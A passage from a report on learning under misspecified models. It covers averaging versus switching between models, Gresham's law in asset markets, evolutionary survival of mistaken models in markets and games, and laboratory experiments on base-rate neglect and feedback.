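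Even so, people seldom average correctly when the prior is given to them. In an experiment reported in *Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2026), participants saw a signal and judged how likely an unknown state was. They knew that a random draw had picked one of two models to produce the signal. The experimenters also told them what each model implied about the state, so participants only had to weight the two predictions.

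Suppose the models are equally likely at first, and the signal had a probability of 60 per cent under one and 40 per cent under the other. If the first model implies an 80 per cent chance of the state and the second implies 30 per cent, the Bayesian answer is

0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60 per cent.

Only 8 per cent of the participants' answers followed this rule. A third came from using the better-fitting model alone, which would give an answer of 80 per cent here, and 12 per cent came from using the worse-fitting one alone. Another 18 per cent came from weighting the models by their initial probabilities, which would give an answer of 55 per cent, as if the signal carried no information about which model was right. Using the better-fitting model alone remained the most common rule when the experimenters gave no probabilities for the models, and even when they added a third model whose prediction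 was the Bayesian answer.

This supports Ba's assumption that people tend to act on one model. It doesn't support her threshold, because the participants had no earlier model that they might have been reluctant to abandon. It also doesn't show that averaging would have made them do worse, which would require looking at what happens to someone who averages correctly.

### An artist who averages

The artist who was unsure of his talent was in effect averaging two models. He gave some weight w to the wrong one (talent 2, demand 1) and the rest to the truth (talent 1, demand 2), and at a w of 0.6 he got stuck at effort 0. His expected profits for any w are:

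- effort 0: 2
- effort 1: 1.5 × w + 2.5 × (1 − w) = 2.5 − w
- effort 2: −1 × w + 1 × (1 − w) = 1 − 2w

Effort 2 is never best, and the artist chooses effort 0 whenever w is above one half. His sales at effort 0 never change w, so he keeps choosing it whether he is 51 or 99 per cent sure of the wrong model.

If w starts below one half, he chooses effort 1, and his sales then tend to show which model is wrong. But a few bad periods can push w above one half before that happens. He then drops to effort 0 and learns nothing more, even though he may only slightly prefer the model that led him to do so. If w starts at 0.4 and the noise in his sales is normal with variance one, this happens in about a third of runs.

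A switcher who starts with the true model and a threshold of 20 would abandon it at most 5 per cent of the time. He does better only because he starts out more committed to the true model. An averager who initially gave that model a probability of 95 per cent would get stuck in about 3 per cent of runs, almost the same as the switcher's rate. In this problem, a short-sighted averager who starts out favouring the true model behaves like a switcher whose threshold equals the averager's initial odds on that model.

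### What one trial is worth

Averaging matters once the artist cares about the future. When w is 0.6, he can try effort 1 for a period at an expected cost of only 0.1. If he then sold more than about 3.9, w would fall below one half and he would stay at effort 1. He thinks the chance of this is about one in three. Allowing for the possibility that he is misled, he expects the trial to raise his profit by about 0.05 in every later period, so it pays for itself within two periods. The trial is worthwhile even if he gives each period only 70 per cent of the weight of the one before.

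A patient switcher who is using the wrong model sees no such benefit, because he acts as if that model were certainly right. Even if the rival is the true model and its Bayes factor is just below his threshold, he will not run the experiment that would decide between them.

Ba thinks this is realistic in organisations that separate decisions from research. The head of a central bank might set policy by the current model, while the research staff compare models on the data that policy produces. Nobody chooses a policy to find out which model is right.

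Patience does not always save the averager either. Suppose he gives each period 95 per cent of the weight of the one before, and w has reached 0.96. A trial would cost him 0.46. Even if it revealed the truth with certainty, he would see only a 4 per cent chance of gaining 0.5 in every later period, which is worth

0.04 × 0.5 × 19 = 0.38 today.

(The factor of 19 is the discounted value of one unit in every later period.) So he doesn't try. Even a perfectly informative trial stops being worthwhile once w reaches about 0.952. If he starts at 0.6 and experiments, bad luck will take w that high in about 4 per cent of runs, unless he gives up sooner. So even the best plan available to him leaves him permanently at the wrong effort at least 4 per cent of the time.

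In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, Easley and Kiefer (1988) studied a Bayesian who discounts the future and can give up some reward now for information that may raise her rewards later. They proved that, under general conditions, her beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth. The optimal plan leads to complete learning in some problems, but they also give a class of examples in which stopping short of the truth is optimal.

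Their result is about a learner whose model contains the truth. She knows she may be giving up too early and has correctly judged that finding out would cost too much. The overconfident artist, who considers only one value for his talent, makes no such judgment. An outside observer could not tell the two apart by watching their effort, but could help them in different ways. The averager might be willing to run a cheaper experiment, while the artist would see no point in one at any positive cost.

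### A price that depends on its own forecasts

The artist's averaging affected only his choice of effort. In a financial market, forecasts help set prices, so averaging can also change the process that the models are meant to describe. Cho and Kasa (2017) showed that this feedback can drive out a model that would have led to correct forecasts if traders had used it alone. Their title, *Gresham's Law of Model Averaging*, refers to the principle that bad money drives out good.

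In their theory, an asset's price depends on observable fundamentals, such as dividends, on the price that traders expect next period, and on noise. One can treat the market as a single trader. She believes that the price equals some coefficient times the fundamentals, plus noise, and she estimates the coefficient from past prices. She overlooks that her own estimate affects it. With the numbers in the paper's simulations, the relationship is roughly

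actual coefficient = 0.05 + 0.95 × estimated coefficient.

If her estimate is 1, the actual coefficient is also 1. This is the rational expectations equilibrium, in which forecasts are right on average even though they influence the price. If her estimate is 1.2, the actual coefficient is 1.19, so the data move her estimate only a twentieth of the way back to 1.

She considers two models. In the constant model, the coefficient never changes, so she gives all past data equal weight and each new price affects her estimate less than the last. If she used only this model, her estimate would converge to 1. In the drifting model, the coefficient changes a little every period, so she discounts old data. If she used only this model, her estimate would fluctuate around 1 forever. Nothing in the economy itself drifts, and the coefficient moves only because she is learning.

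The trader forecasts with a weighted average of the two estimates and revises the weights by Bayes' rule. Suppose that the constant estimate has settled at 1 and the drifting one happens to be 1.2:

| Weight on the drifting model | Actual coefficient | Error of the constant model | Error of the drifting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.095 | 0.095 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

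Each model predicts better when the trader relies on it more. The two are equally accurate when she puts a weight of about 0.53 on the drifting model. Below that weight the evidence tends to favour the constant model, and above it the drifting one, so she is nearly certain of one or the other most of the time. If the feedback were below 0.5 instead of at 0.95, the drifting model would predict worse than the constant one even with all the weight, and the problem would disappear.

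### Why the unstable model wins

The trader can leave the constant model more easily than the drifting one. Suppose nearly all the weight is on the constant model, and an unusual run of shocks pushes its estimate away from 1. The estimate returns slowly, because it relies heavily on old data and the price has moved with it. In the meantime, the constant model's forecasts are slightly biased. The drifting model's estimate adjusts faster but has some extra noise. If the trader assumes a smaller drift, there is less of this noise, so a smaller bias in the constant model is enough for the drifting model to predict better. The drifting model then gains weight, which makes the actual coefficient less stable and so favours the drifting model further.

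For the weight to shift back to the constant model, that model would have to predict better over a long stretch of data, even though it does worse on average. Cho and Kasa prove that as the assumed drift shrinks towards zero, the long-run share of time in which the drifting model has nearly all the weight tends to one, however little weight the trader gave it at first. In a companion article, *Model averaging and persistent disagreement*, they find that beliefs converge to the rational expectations equilibrium under complete faith in the stationary model, but that "even a grain of doubt" prevents this.

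In *Bayesian Model Averaging*, Evans, Honkapohja and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in a market where the price depends on people's forecasts of it. The model with changing parameters could win in the long run, depending mainly on how strongly forecasts affected the price. Evans and colleagues relied on simulations, while Cho and Kasa formally analyzed the asset market.

### How often, and how much it matters

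Cho and Kasa's simulations gave less dramatic results than the theorem. They ran 10,000 markets for 2,000 periods each, starting with equal weights on the two models. When the assumed variance of the drift was 0.0005 per period, the drifting model had won by the end in about 60 per cent of runs, and prices were 93 per cent more volatile than under the constant model. When the variance was 0.00001, the drifting model won in more than 80 per cent of runs, but volatility was only 13 per cent higher.

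The drifting model therefore wins most reliably when the assumed drift is small and the model does the least damage. The theorem describes the extreme case, where the drift nearly vanishes. At the larger drift, which gives old data about as little weight as applied studies do, averaging did only somewhat worse than choosing a model by coin toss. Some of these markets would also have switched from one model to the other later. Cho and Kasa acknowledge that either model can dominate for a long time, so whether a market is calm or volatile depends partly on its history. They speculate that a financial crisis could push a market into the volatile state and leave it there long after the crisis ended.

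The trader would find it hard to notice that the coefficient doesn't really drift. At the larger drift, with all the weight on the drifting model, an error in her estimate takes about 200 periods to shrink by half. This looks very much like a coefficient that wanders freely, and Cho and Kasa note that standard tests can need thousands of observations to tell the difference. A forecaster who believed in the constant model would also find little evidence against it, because he would mistake the movement in the coefficient for noise, so he and the trader could disagree for a very long time while looking at the same prices.

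### Would a better method avoid the trap?

Since the constant model is the drifting model with a drift of zero, a single trader could estimate the amount of drift instead of averaging two fixed values. Cho and Kasa raise this objection themselves. They examine a simpler market in which fundamentals never change, and ask how quickly one trader should discount old data if everyone else discounts it at a given rate. They find a stable equilibrium in which each new price moves the estimate by 10 to 15 per cent of the forecast error. If the others think the coefficient drifts, a single trader can't forecast better by assuming it drifts less.

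The exercise shows that the volatile outcome can sustain itself, but not that traders who estimate the drift would reach it from a calm start. Everyone could also believe in a drift of zero and be right, and Cho and Kasa mention in a footnote that their numerical method is poorly suited to finding this equilibrium.

They also consider a market in which two groups of forecasters each use one model and send their forecasts to a policymaker, who averages them. The forecasters know that the policymaker combines their forecasts and that the result affects the price. The drifting model still wins in the same limit. However, neither group fully understands the market, because each has a simplified view of how the other learns. Traders who knew the true price equation would realise that they were reacting to their own forecasts, and would use a constant coefficient.

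As a remedy, Cho and Kasa prefer the method from their work on central banks, in which the learner keeps one model until it fails a statistical test, then draws another at random. In simulations with the larger assumed drifts, the trader used the constant model most of the time. As the assumed drift shrank, the share of time spent on the constant model approached one half, because the two models became almost identical. The 2016 version of the paper concludes that the constant model "would prevail" under such testing, which is a stronger claim than its theoretical result of one half.

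Ba's switching rule would make the starting model matter more. If the trader uses only the constant model and has already learned the coefficient of 1, the drifting model doesn't affect the price until she adopts it. The constant model is then correct, so by Ville's inequality she has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever leaving it with a switching threshold of 20. If she starts with the drifting model, her use of it makes the coefficient move as the model predicts. The constant model then fits worse, so the Bayes factor does not favour switching to it, even though prices would fluctuate less if she did.

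## A population in which the models that earn more spread

So far in this report, learners have given up a model only because of evidence against it. But people also copy neighbours who are doing well, and firms with costly misconceptions go bankrupt. A model can then spread or die out because of what its users earn, even if nobody checks how well it fits the data.

Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) study this process in *Which misspecifications persist?* Their population is very large, and each generation goes through three steps.

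1. Each person inherits a model, but not her predecessor's beliefs about its parameters. She sees the actions and outcomes of the whole previous generation.
2. She finds the parameter values that fit these data best and takes the action that is best under them.
3. Models whose users earn more on average gain a larger share of the next generation.

Children can literally inherit a model from their parents, since an overconfident parent may also be overconfident about her children. Inheritance can also represent imitation, which is more plausible for a seller's beliefs about demand. If everyone uses the same model and behaviour no longer changes, the population is in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, though different people may take different actions.

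Suppose a few people adopt a wider model, which keeps all the old parameter values and adds some new ones. Fudenberg and Lanzani call this a mutation. The equilibrium resists the mutation if behaviour can return to what it was before, provided the group of mutants is small enough. This is a weak requirement, because only one of the possible paths has to lead back.

A mutation can succeed in two ways. Through the direct channel, the wider model leads to a better action, so its users earn more and multiply. Through the indirect channel, the mutants earn no more than anyone else, but their actions produce data that lead users of the old model to change what they do.

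If the wider model fits the existing data no better than the old one, neither channel has to operate. The old parameter values are still among the best-fitting ones, so the mutants can keep behaving like everyone else. Every self-confirming equilibrium therefore resists every mutation, because its predictions are already exactly right. A mutation that adds the true process will overturn any equilibrium that is not self-confirming and whose action is not the best one available.

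### The seller's demand curve

Fudenberg and Lanzani illustrate smaller mutations with a population of sellers who choose between prices of 2 and 10 and believe that demand is a straight line. As before, sellers actually earn 68 on average at the low price and 20 at the high price.

In one version, the sellers consider demand slopes from 1.5 to 2.5 and intercepts from 28 to 32. In the only equilibrium, a quarter of them charge 2 and the rest charge 10. They all believe the intercept is 30 and the slope is 2.5, so both prices seem to bring in 50, but they actually earn 32 on average.

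Suppose a few sellers also allow slopes up to 2.6. Their best fit is a slope of 2.6 with an intercept of 30.8. This predicts revenue of 51.2 at the low price and 48 at the high one, so they all charge the low price, 2, and earn 68. If the population went back to its old mixture of prices, these sellers would still earn more than the others and their share would keep growing, so the old equilibrium can't survive.

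In the other version, the slope must lie between 3 and 3⅓ and the intercept between 33 and 40. Sellers believe the highest value of each, so both prices seem to bring in 66.7. Any mixture in which 87.5 to 97.2 per cent of sellers charge the low price is an equilibrium. Whether a mixture resists small mutations depends on which limit constrains the mutants most.

| Share charging 2 | Average revenue | Limit that a few sellers relax | Price they then choose | Their revenue |
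|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63.2 | Slope, to 3.4 | 2 | 68 |
| 97.2% | 66.7 | Intercept, to 40.1 | 10 | 20 |

When a fair number of sellers charge 10, their low sales stand out most in the data. Mutants explain this with a steeper slope, which makes the low price look better. When more than about 97 per cent of sellers charge 2, the data mostly show sales at that price slightly above the prediction. Mutants then raise the intercept, which makes the high price look better, and they earn far less than everyone else. The equilibria that resist small mutations earn at least 66.6 out of a possible 68, so this error can last only if it costs the sellers less than 1.5.

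The second result depends on the limit on the slope. The seller in the first section allowed slopes up to 3.5. If she raised her intercept to 40.1, she could also raise her slope to about 3.37. She would then prefer the low price, and her model would spread.

### Which errors small mutations can't remove

An equilibrium resists all sufficiently small mutations if its action is strictly best under every best-fitting parameter value, because a slightly different belief then leads to the same action. It also resists them if the best-fitting values lie strictly inside the model's limits, because widening those limits then adds no value that fits better. The sellers met neither condition, since they were indifferent between the prices and their beliefs were at the edge of what their model allowed.

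The protection that a strictly best action gives a wrong model can disappear when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For example, the instructor who credits his criticism with his students' improvement is certain that a student's ability fully carries over from one performance to the next, when in fact the performances are unrelated. He therefore criticises some good performances, which he dislikes doing. An instructor who assumed slightly less carry-over would think criticism a little less effective and use it a little less often. Even this small change would make him better off, so his model would spread.

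### Dropping an assumption and overshooting

A larger mutation drops one assumption entirely and keeps the rest. Fudenberg and Lanzani give the example of Tycho Brahe's astronomy, in which the sun circles the earth and the other bodies circle the earth and sun together. Relaxing either assumption alone would not have improved its predictions. This may help explain why earth-centred astronomy lasted so long.

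Even when dropping an assumption does improve the fit, it can make people worse off. In another of the paper's examples, workers treat a progressive tax as a flat rate and work too hard. (The published numbers do not quite work: at the flat rate of 21 per cent given there, an effort of 4 looks better than the supposed equilibrium effort of 5. The version below changes the costs and simplifies the randomness.)

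A worker chooses an effort of 3, 4 or 5, and her income is one unit above or below her effort with equal probability. The tax takes a sixth of income up to 5⅓ and eleven twelfths of any income above that. At effort 5 she earns 4 or 6 and pays 0.67 or 1.5 in tax, which is 16.7 or 25 per cent of her income. She takes the average, 20.8 per cent, as the flat rate.

Suppose a few workers drop the assumption of a flat rate and allow the tax to be a quadratic curve through zero. Exactly one such curve fits both tax bills:

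tax = income² / 24.

The table gives each effort's expected payoff after tax and cost.

| Effort | Cost | Payoff if the tax were flat | Payoff if the tax followed the curve | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2.38 | 2.58 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2.42 | 2.54 | 2.58 |
| 5 | 1.38 | 2.58 | 2.54 | 2.54 |

The best effort is 4. Workers who believe in a flat rate choose 5, while those who believe in the curve choose 3 and earn even less than the flat-rate workers. The curve believers are right that the tax is progressive, but they have only seen incomes near the point where the rate jumps. The curve spreads that jump over all incomes, so it exaggerates the tax on moving from effort 3 to 4. Data from effort 3 would contradict the curve, but nearly all the data they learn from still come from people at effort 5. Because they earn less, their model dies out and the incorrect flat-rate model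 survives.

People with different tastes are more likely to produce the data that a mutation needs. Suppose a buyer bids for goods worth 1, 2 or 3 to their sellers, with probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, and each good is worth 3.1 more to her than to its seller. Each seller asks for what the good is worth to him, and if the buyer bids at least that much, she pays her bid. She doesn't realise that higher asking prices mean better goods. If she bids 2, the goods she gets are worth an average of 1.75 to their sellers, and she assumes that the more expensive ones are no better. She expects a bid of 3 to earn her 1.85 on average, less than the 1.90 she earns by bidding 2, but it would actually earn her 2.27.

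If all buyers are like her, nobody ever buys at 3, and they learn nothing about expensive goods by dropping the assumption. If some value the goods more and bid 3, their purchases show that expensive goods are better. Fudenberg and Lanzani conclude that errors like this one should last longer in closed groups whose members have similar preferences.

### Mistakes that teach other people

The indirect channel lets a mutation change behaviour even though it makes its own users worse off. Fudenberg and Lanzani give the example of thalidomide. Doctors had used the drug for insomnia and believed that morning sickness had no treatment. Then they noticed a similarity between patients with insomnia and those with morning sickness, and began prescribing it to pregnant women, which terribly harmed their babies. Doctors also learned from this harm that the drug stops blood vessels from growing. They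 already knew that doing this safely would slow myeloma, a blood cancer, so thalidomide became a successful treatment for it. Someone who still believed that morning sickness was untreatable could accept this use too.

A numerical example in the paper works the same way. Option A succeeds two thirds of the time, B one third and C three quarters. Everyone is certain that A and B each succeed half the time, and thinks C is no better. They all choose A, so they learn nothing about C.

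A few people then allow the success rate of A to differ slightly from one half. They wrongly assume that a second, unrelated event is as likely as A's success, when it happens only a quarter of the time. They pool data on the two and estimate a rate of about 46 per cent, so they switch to B and earn half as much as before. But their choice of B reveals how often C succeeds. People still using the old model can learn from this without changing their assumptions, and they move to C.

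### When a wrong belief changes what rivals do

In all these examples, a person's payoff depends only on her own action and on chance. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2025) studies people who meet in pairs and play a game. Each player can see which model her opponent uses. She estimates her own model's best-fitting parameters from all her matches, then plays what seems best against users of each model. As before, a model spreads when its users actually earn more than others do.

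The first example is a market with two firms that each choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 14 minus total output on average, and each unit costs 2 to make. Two firms that know this produce 4 units each. The price is 6, and each firm earns 4 × (6 − 2) = 16.

Now suppose a few firms are certain that an extra unit lowers the price by only half as much as it does. They estimate the rest of the demand curve from the prices they see. When one of these firms competes with a correct firm, it produces 6 units. The correct firm sees this and cuts its own output to 3, which is its best response. The price is then 5, which leaves a profit of 3 per unit, so the mistaken firm earns 18 and the correct one earns 9.

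While the mistaken firms are rare, nearly all their matches are against correct firms, so they earn about 18 on average and the correct firms earn about 16. The mistaken firms' model also predicts the price perfectly. They believe the price is 9.5 minus half of total output, which gives 5 when total output is 9.

The mistaken firm succeeds because its rival cuts output in response. If the correct firm could not tell what kind of rival it faced, it would produce 4 units as usual. The mistaken firm would then produce about 5.3 units and earn about 14.2, less than it would have earned by knowing the truth. In a single-person problem there is no rival to respond, so a wrong model can at best lead to the same action as the truth.

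If nearly all firms made this error, the industry as a whole would be worse off, with each firm producing 4.8 units and earning about 11.5 instead of 16. A rare firm with the correct model would earn even less, about 10.2, because it would keep cutting its output in response to its rivals. The correct model therefore could not spread again if only a few firms adopted it.

### Why it can help to keep learning

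Economists have long known that commitment raises profits in games like this one. A firm that could choose its output first would also produce 6 units, and economists call its profit the Stackelberg payoff. A fixed false belief can act as such a commitment. He and Libgober show that a false model whose users keep learning can earn even more when the game varies.

One of their examples has two equally likely games, in which each player picks one of three actions. Players who know the truth succeed with probability 0.3 in the first game and 0.4 in the second, or 0.35 on average. The table shows what a rare player would get by committing to each action when opponents who know the truth respond in their own interest.

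| Commitment | First game | Second game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Always action 2 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Always action 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Action 2 in the first game, action 1 in the second | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

No single commitment beats 0.35, and He and Libgober prove that no other fixed belief about the game does either. But suppose a player thinks that her success depends only on her own action, and that one of the first two columns gives the probabilities. If she wrongly applies the first column to the second game, she picks action 2 and expects to succeed 30 per cent of the time. She succeeds only 14 per cent of the time, the rate in the second column, so she changes her belief and picks action 1. She makes the best commitment in each game without ever understanding that her opponent's response produces these numbers.

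Learning can also make a bias succeed only once it is common. In an investment game from the same paper, each player invests 1 or 2. With convenient numbers, the payoffs are:

| | Opponent invests 1 | Opponent invests 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invest 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Invest 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Investing 1 is always better for the individual, so players with the correct model do that. Biased players overestimate how much one player's investment raises the return on the other's, by an amount that depends on the data they see.

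When the biased players are rare, they mostly meet people who invest 1, and the resulting data make their error so large that they invest 2 against everyone. They earn 0.5 against correct players, who earn 2 against each other. When nearly everyone is biased, the data come from pairs who both invest 2, and the overestimate is smaller. Biased players then invest 2 with each other and earn 2.5, but they invest only 1 with a correct player, who earns 2. Biased players therefore earn less than correct players when the bias is rare and more when it is common. He and Libgober prove that this reversal cannot happen if both groups' beliefs about the game are fixed.

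Which bias spreads also depends on who meets whom. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications*, He and Libgober (2020) consider firms that receive private but related signals about demand. Some firms overestimate how closely the signals are related. After good news, such a firm expects its rival to produce a lot, so it produces less itself. But if it also has to learn how strongly output affects the price, it sees the price fall less than it expected, concludes that output has little effect, and produces more. This second effect is stronger. Firms that produce more do well against rivals with correct beliefs, while firms that produce less do well if they mostly meet each other, so learning can reverse which bias spreads.

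Correct and wrong models can also coexist. Suppose two players take turns to stop a game or let it continue, for up to ten turns. Each continuation adds 1 to their total payoff, but a player who continues gets 2 less than he would have by stopping if his opponent stops next. Players with the correct model expect each other to stop, so when two of them meet, the first stops immediately and both get nothing. Players with the wrong model think an opponent is equally likely to stop at each of his turns, and in one equilibrium they continue until the last turn. They average 4.5 against each other and 3 against correct players, who average 5.5 against them. The two groups do equally well when three quarters of the population has the wrong model. In a more competitive version, where a player gets nothing if the opponent stops, the correct model does better regardless of how many players have it.

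### When the correct model is safe

He and Libgober identify several cases in which no small group of entrants is sure to earn more than the users of the correct model. They assume here that players know each other's strategies and that a player with the correct model can tell from her data which game she is in.

- Each player's payoff doesn't depend on what others do.
- Users of the correct model already get the Stackelberg payoff in every game they may face.
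- There is only one game, and players can't tell which model an opponent uses.
- The entrants' model adds possibilities to the correct one without removing any. They can then settle on the same true beliefs and earn the same.

The last case explains why Fudenberg and Lanzani would not count the mistaken firms as a mutation. Those firms replace the true slope of demand with a false one. If they kept the true slope and also considered others, they could still believe the true one given the data.

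### Judging a model by its fit or by its earnings

A model that fits better can still die out, as happens in the population of sellers in which 97.2 per cent charge the low price. The mutants' model, with an intercept of 40.1, predicts sales better than the model with an intercept of 40. On the population's data, the Bayes factor in its favour would reach 20 after about 64 periods, so a switcher who considered it would adopt it. But it leads its users to charge 10 and earn 20, while the others earn 66.7 on average, so it disappears from the population.

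The sellers have a better combination of belief and action available than their equilibrium. If they all charged 2 and believed in an intercept of 40 with a slope of 3, they would predict their sales exactly and earn 68. But they can't stay there, because under that belief they would expect to earn more by charging 10. In *Rational beliefs when the truth is not an option*, Massari and Newton (2022) find that when the true model is unavailable, making beliefs and actions consistent with each other generally maximises neither fit nor payoff. They propose a learning rule that targets fit and payoff directly, and for suitable settings it selects the models that evolution would favour.

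The overconfident artist is an example of the opposite case, in which a more profitable model fails because it fits the data no better. The true model would raise his profit from 2 to 2.5, but at effort 0 both models predict the same sales, so by Ba's equivalence theorem his model can survive the comparison.

Selection by earnings would help only if some artists replaced the wrong model with the true one. They would earn 2.5, and their model would spread. If they instead added the true model to the wrong one, the data at effort 0 would give them no reason to prefer it, and they could keep choosing effort 0. Fudenberg and Lanzani consider adding a model the more plausible mutation, because they see little reason for a new generation to discard the explanation that fits best.

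## Laboratory subjects who are told how their evidence is produced

Most of the learners discussed so far are hypothetical. The seaweed farmers are real, but nobody knows exactly what they believed or which data they used. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the true process, decides what subjects hear about it, and can show them data that don't depend on their choices.

Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, gave subjects a problem that most people get wrong, followed by 200 rounds of feedback. A computer draws one of 100 projects at random, of which 15 are successes and 85 are failures. It then runs a test on the project that is right 80 per cent of the time. Subjects had to say how likely the project is to be a success if the test is positive and if it is negative.

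Of the 15 successes, 12 would test positive on average, and so would 17 of the 85 failures. After a positive test, the probability of success is therefore

(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 41 per cent.

After a negative test, the probability of success is 0.03 / 0.71, or about 4 per cent. Many people instead answer 80 per cent after a positive test and 20 per cent after a negative one. They take the test's reliability as the answer and forget that successes are rare, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect.

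The main experiment split 128 students equally into an informed group, which knew both numbers (15 and 80 per cent), and an uninformed group, which knew neither and had to guess at first. After each round, everyone saw the test result and whether the project had succeeded, and a list of all past rounds stayed on the screen.

In the first round, 56 per cent of the informed subjects answered 80 and 20, and fewer than 5 per cent gave the correct answers. Their average belief after a positive test was 64 per cent. It fell to 53 by round 100 and was 54 at round 200. The uninformed subjects ended closer to the truth, starting at 60 and reaching 47 by round 100 and 46 by round 200. The difference came from the subjects who had started with 80 and 20. Without them, the two groups' final beliefs were statistically indistinguishable.

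About 13 per cent of the informed subjects answered 80 and 20 in both the first round and the last. Those answers fit the data worse than the correct ones, by about 0.18 in log-likelihood per round, so the Bayes factor in favour of the correct answers reaches 20 after about 17 rounds and is typically in the quadrillions after 200. Reluctance to switch can't explain this unless the subjects required absurdly strong evidence before switching. Self-produced data can't explain it either, because the subjects' answers didn't affect which projects the computer drew. These subjects must have either failed to consider a better answer or failed to use the record in front of them.

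### Why the feedback did so little

Esponda and colleagues ran further treatments to find out why. The table shows the average belief at round 200 after a positive test, for which the correct answer is 41.

| What subjects received | Informed | Uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback round by round | 54 | 46 |
| The same, plus a message that their first answers were wrong | 43 | – |
| Feedback with a running table of frequencies | 44 | 41 |

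The message brought subjects who had started with 80 and 20 to an average of 45, close to the 41 of the others in that treatment, without giving the right answers or explaining the mistake. These subjects were evidently able to learn from the list of past rounds once they had a reason to. A hint alone worked here, whereas the seaweed farmers' table had combined a hint with the finished calculation and a recommendation.

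The running table showed how often, for example, projects with a positive test had succeeded so far, so subjects did not have to keep count themselves. They also had to type the frequencies back in every 20 rounds. Even so, 8 per cent of the informed subjects answered 80 and 20 at both the beginning and the end.

In another pair of treatments, subjects could lock in their answers at any point and see no more feedback, though this did not let them go home early. Only half of the informed subjects chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94 per cent of the uninformed. This fits the theory of Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues, in which people ignore data that their model implies are useless. But some informed subjects locked in early because they had already used the numbers well, and the twelve who never moved from 80 and 20 kept watching the results until round 61 on average.

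Esponda and colleagues also estimated how much of the gap between the groups came from confidence and how much from inattention. In their model, a subject treats her first answer as if it rested on some number of past observations, then takes in only a fraction of the new ones. For beliefs after a positive test, they estimated that informed subjects' first answer counted as 4.2 observations and that these subjects took in 10 per cent of what they saw. Uninformed subjects' first answer counted as 2.2 observations, and they took in 18 per cent.

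Two hundred rounds produce about 59 positive tests. At the end, an informed subject therefore still gives her first answer a weight of

4.2 / (4.2 + 0.10 × 59) ≈ 42 per cent,

compared with 17 per cent for an uninformed one. If she had been as attentive as the uninformed, the weight would have been 28 per cent, so inattention accounts for roughly half the gap. If she had taken in everything, it would have been under 7 per cent. A prior worth four observations is hardly entrenched, and it lasted mainly because she used so little of the evidence.

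The experiment therefore tests two explanations for a lasting error, an entrenched prior and ignored data, and finds support for both. It does not test Ba's switching rule, because nobody offered the subjects a rival model. Some subjects changed their answers gradually, as if they were learning within one model, while others changed them suddenly after many rounds, as if they had replaced it. Esponda and colleagues note that they did not design the experiment to distinguish these two processes.

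Once both groups had seen enough summarised feedback to get close to the right answers, they faced a new problem that tested whether they had understood their mistake or merely copied the frequencies. In this problem, 95 of 100 cases were successes and the test was right 85 per cent of the time. Both groups knew these numbers. About 47 per cent of the formerly uninformed subjects neglected the base rate, against 25 per cent of the informed. The informed subjects had learned something general, but on average they still put the chance of success at only 85 per cent after a positive test and 41 per cent after a negative one, when the correct answers were 99 and 77.

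### A vote that looks like a gamble

Base-rate neglect might be a special case, so Esponda and colleagues also tested a different mistake. A subject and a computer each vote for one of two options. Option 1 pays $6. Option 2 pays $10 if a random number from 1 to 100 is above 60, and nothing otherwise, but option 2 takes effect only if both vote for it. The computer has access to the number and votes for option 2 only when that option pays $10.

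Voting for option 2 is therefore safe. The subject gets $10 when the computer votes the same way and $6 when it doesn't, for an average of $7.60. If she overlooks the computer's information, she thinks she is choosing between a certain $6 and a 40 per cent chance of $10, and she votes for option 1.

If she then saw only her own payoffs, she would see $6 in every round, just as she expected. This would be a self-confirming equilibrium, like the overconfident artist's. Esponda and colleagues wanted to rule out this explanation, so they showed all subjects the payoffs of other participants who had voted each way.

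After 99 rounds, 57 per cent of subjects who knew all the rules voted for option 2, compared with 75 per cent of subjects who started without knowing the payoffs or the computer's rule. Among subjects whose first vote was wrong, the figures were 43 and 70 per cent. The fully informed subjects were also more confident in their first vote.

The difference nearly vanished when the experimenters described the same options in a needlessly complicated way. The choice no longer looked like a simple gamble, and subjects who knew the rules were less sure of themselves. By the end, 70 per cent of them voted correctly, against 73 per cent of subjects who didn't know the rules. People seem to learn more easily from feedback when they know they are confused than when they have misunderstood a problem that looks simple.

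### Two models on the table

In Aina and Schneider's experiment, subjects had two explicit rival models, and they used the better-fitting one alone far more often than they averaged the two correctly. The same data can also show whether people choose between models again each time or stay with one.

In one of the problems, the computer picks bag A or bag B with equal probability and draws a ball from it. The two models disagree about what the bags contain:

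| | Bag A | Bag B |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 purple, 5 orange | 3 purple, 3 orange |
| Second model | 5 purple, 1 orange | 1 purple, 5 orange |

A purple ball has a probability of 1/3 under the first model and 1/2 under the second, so the second fits better, and it implies an 83 per cent chance of bag A. An orange ball has a probability of 2/3 under the first model and 1/2 under the second, so the first fits better, and it implies a 62.5 per cent chance of bag A. Someone who always adopts the better-fitting model becomes more confident in bag A whichever ball she sees. This can't happen to a Bayesian, whose belief in bag A rises to 60 per cent after a purple ball and falls to 43 per cent after an orange one.

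Some subjects faced the same problem twice and saw a different colour each time, which gave Aina and Schneider 300 pairs of answers. In half of these pairs, the subject's belief moved in the same direction after both colours. Carelessness does not explain this, because the share of such pairs was below 10 per cent in a later study where both models pointed towards the same bag.

About 23 per cent of the pairs matched the better-fitting model both times, 11 per cent matched the same model both times, 10 per cent gave the models equal weight both times, and 3 per cent were correct averages. Few people stuck with one model whatever they saw. But the subjects had no history with either model, so this is a weak test of inertia. In the *Sticky Models* experiment, by contrast, subjects formed their own models from partial data, and their early models had a lasting influence.

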